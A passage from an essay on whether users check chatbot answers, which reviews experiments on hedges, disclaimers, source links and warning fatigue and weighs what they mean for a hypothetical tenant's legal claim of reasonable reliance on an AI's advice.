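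The effect was much smaller when people saw a full answer with reasons and sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer unaided. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

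One group saw no hedges. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

| What the group saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Reported their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
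| Half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |

The first-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, apparently mostly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that may have been due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or agreement, so the results do not show that a chatbot should always say "I". The first-person group was less interested in using the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5, against 3.36 for the impersonal group and 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though the evidence for them is stronger.

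The earlier tenant calculation assumed that a warning makes one user in five check the answer, and the experiment also provides a rough test of that assumption. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web on 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the others, a difference of 11 points. At that rate, a hedge on a 90% reliable answer would save the average tenant about $5.50 instead of $10. The hedge would still be worth including, but the case for having the chatbot look up the rule itself would be stronger.

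Hedging some answers might make the others look safer than they are. In a possible sign of this, the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person group showed no such increase. These estimates come from separate analyses, so they justify little more than testing for the problem.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people how likely a model's answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and covered academic subjects and trivia. The researchers compared people's judgements with the models' internal probabilities for the same answers. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the model's probability was higher for the right one between 75% and 78% of the time. People who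 read the model's ordinary explanation rated the right one higher only 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

People had more confidence in long explanations, which typically ran 64 to 115 words depending on the model, than in versions of 24 to 34 words. But the longer explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that adds three paragraphs on the history of tenancy law to the answer "one month" may therefore make a tenant more confident in the figure without giving her any better reason to believe it.

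Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" on the least confident answers and "I am sure" on the most confident. People's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Overall, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

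The two experiments probably differed because Kim's participants could search the web, while those in the other study had to rely on their own knowledge, and most had almost none. A hedge is probably most useful when it also tells people where to look.

Both experiments used models that are well out of date. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews many related studies but lists no direct repeat of either with a current model. How people read "I'm not sure" has presumably changed less than the models have. A bigger problem is that Kim and colleagues made half the answers wrong so they could measure the effect, while someone whose chatbot has seemed right for months may pay less attention to its hedges.

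*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations between pieces of information made them less likely to click links or search the web, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A developer that adds such markings to show it has taken care could end up with users who check less.

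### General notices, links and repetition

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a notice like the one under the tenant's chat window on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half also saw the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. But the students were already reluctant to follow the advice, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The trial is weaker evidence about a tenant who has no view of her own.

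Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a reminder within the answer worked better. They recruited 400 people to answer law-school admission questions and to estimate the number of objects in pictures, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it, because the system might not know the user's full situation. On the law-school questions, people rejected bad advice 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without it, and they were no less willing to follow good advice. Highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high also made people reject more bad advice, but they seemed to follow good advice less often. On the estimation task, nothing clearly improved how well people told good advice from bad.

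The reminder did better than highlighting on one of the two tasks, even though it was the same every time and so was closer to a disclaimer. This is some evidence against the view that a hedge on a particular claim always works better than a general statement. The reminder may have worked because it was an instruction in plain language. However, each person saw it only four times.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports the best result for general warnings. In two experiments with 3,208 people in total, a general warning reduced the change in people's attitudes and beliefs by about 46%. The result may not carry over to factual advice, because a tenant who doubts a chatbot's answer of "one month" still needs a number, whereas a voter who resists its argument can keep the opinion she already had.

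Few studies run long enough to show whether people stop noticing a warning. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown during real chatbot conversations, notes that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings, and calls for longer trials. In *CRiDiT* (2026), which tested ways to correct misplaced trust, a fixed warning left users' trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 steps where they trusted the system too much. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more because of it.

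The evidence for linking to sources is somewhat better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large 2025 experiment, also led by Sunnie Kim, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete. They also describe a 2023 study in which telling people where a system tended to fail helped them catch its errors. For the tenant, such a warning might be "I often get local housing rules wrong", which is more specific than the notice under the chat window and would not require the model to judge its confidence in each answer.

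### Why the results differ

All three kinds of evidence suggest that many people use AI answers without visibly checking them. The findings differ on how many people do this and how much wording matters.

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as checking. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, participants said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, but had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. A survey would count this person as checking sources when a browsing record would not.

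The setting also matters. Even 31% is far above the 1% in Pew's records. People in an experiment know that someone will mark their answers, and they have set aside the time. Someone using Google may only want to settle an argument. The tenant has more at stake than either, but no researcher has asked her to be accurate, so she falls between them.

Higher stakes may not make the tenant more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI were much less willing to withhold an answer, even when the AI was wrong, and their confidence nearly doubled. Offering money for accuracy did not restore their willingness to admit ignorance. The tenant might have phoned the council if she had been left with "I don't know", but she may see no need to once she has an answer.

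Training does not guarantee that users will catch AI errors either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was sound. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations reduced accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

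### When foreseeable reliance is also reasonable

Given this evidence, a company would struggle to claim that it did not expect people to act on its chatbot's answers without checking them. It may learn more from its own records than from any published study, because it can see how often users open a link or ask a follow-up question. A judge would still want evidence about people like the tenant. Mr Scullion lost his claim over his buy-to-let flat partly because nobody could show how buy-to-let buyers behaved, and a court might be equally cautious about general figures on Google searches.

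It is harder to say whether unchecked reliance is reasonable. The tenant can argue that the legal test is what a sensible person in her position would do, and that sensible people evidently rely on AI answers without checking them. Training and financial incentives do not reliably stop them. If a company designs a product for people who lack expertise and knows how they use it, it seems unfair to let the company call its ordinary customer unreasonable. The judges in *Smith v Eric S Bush* used evidence about most house buyers in a similar way.

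The argument against her is that a common habit can still be careless. Judge Hand did not accept common practice as an excuse for the tugs' missing radios, and a company could argue that it doesn't excuse users who skip checks either. Chatbots' mistakes are widely known, the company warns of them in the notice under the chat window, and many of the Australians who told researchers they had skipped a check at work probably knew they should have made one.

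The second argument is right that numbers alone are not enough. The house buyers had good reasons for not checking, and the tenant needs some too. How good the tenant's reasons are depends first on how much time or money checking takes. It may take a few seconds if the chatbot links to a page that states the rule, or cost $300 if only a lawyer can settle the question.

A link makes checking easier, so it weakens the claim of a user who doesn't click, even if the company knows that hardly anyone does. This gives the company an odd incentive to add links, because they could provide a legal defence while protecting very few people. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not accept a link as a defence, and the click data give that decision some support. But *Steel v NRAM*, where the lender failed to open its own file, supports the company's defence when the user had good reason to check.

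Marketing can make it more reasonable for a user to rely on an AI system despite a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts the disclaimer also promotes the system, and that the promotion can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is supposed to raise. They cite DoNotPay, which the US Federal Trade Commission penalised $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. A customer who believes such an advertisement has a good reason not to hire a lawyer.

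The user's knowledge also matters, though the studies cast some doubt on the idea that experts protect themselves. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their knowledge of a subject more highly were no better at judging when the model was right. The trial with physicians also makes it hard to blame a layperson for missing an error in a fluent answer. But a court could still expect more of a letting agent, who might miss the error too but knows where to look up the rule.

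### Whether accuracy makes checking unnecessary

A good record of accuracy gives users a reason not to check. On the earlier figures, a $10 check is worthwhile for the tenant if the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, but not if the chance is 1%.

She seldom knows how likely the chatbot is to be right, though. Her impression of it comes largely from answers she never checked, so "it has always been right" may mean only that she has never noticed an error. Published scores can mislead her as well. In a 2026 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, three models working alone identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The trial shows that a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people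 will do with it. It doesn't isolate the effect of reliance, because a user might have described the symptoms badly or ignored good advice.

Greater accuracy may also make each remaining error more harmful, because fewer people catch it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Suppose 10,000 tenants each ask about their notice period, a check costs $10 and always reveals the right answer, and acting on a wrong answer costs $600. The shares of users who check are invented:

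| Accuracy | Users who check | Wrong answers acted on | Average loss per wrong answer | Total cost, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 600 | $360 | $400,000 |
| 92% | 5% | 760 | $570 | $461,000 |
| 99% | 5% | 95 | $570 | $62,000 |

A small improvement in an AI's accuracy can leave users worse off if it persuades them to stop checking answers before the AI is reliable enough to justify that trust. A large improvement makes them much better off, even though each error does more damage when users don't check.

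A tenant who relied on a chatbot without checking, knowing it was right only 90% of the time, might lose her claim. One who relied on a chatbot that was right 99% of the time has a better claim because her reliance was reasonable. Greater accuracy can therefore strengthen a user's claim, and a developer could complain that the law punishes it for improving its product. But reasonable reliance is only one element, and a company whose chatbot is right 99% of the time has often taken all the care a court would require. It would lose mainly where it had failed to take an easy precaution. Suppose the remaining errors all affect one town, where tenants have been reporting for months that the chatbot gives the wrong notice period. The next tenant there could reasonably trust the chatbot's overall record, but the developer should know from the reports that its answer to her is likely to be wrong.
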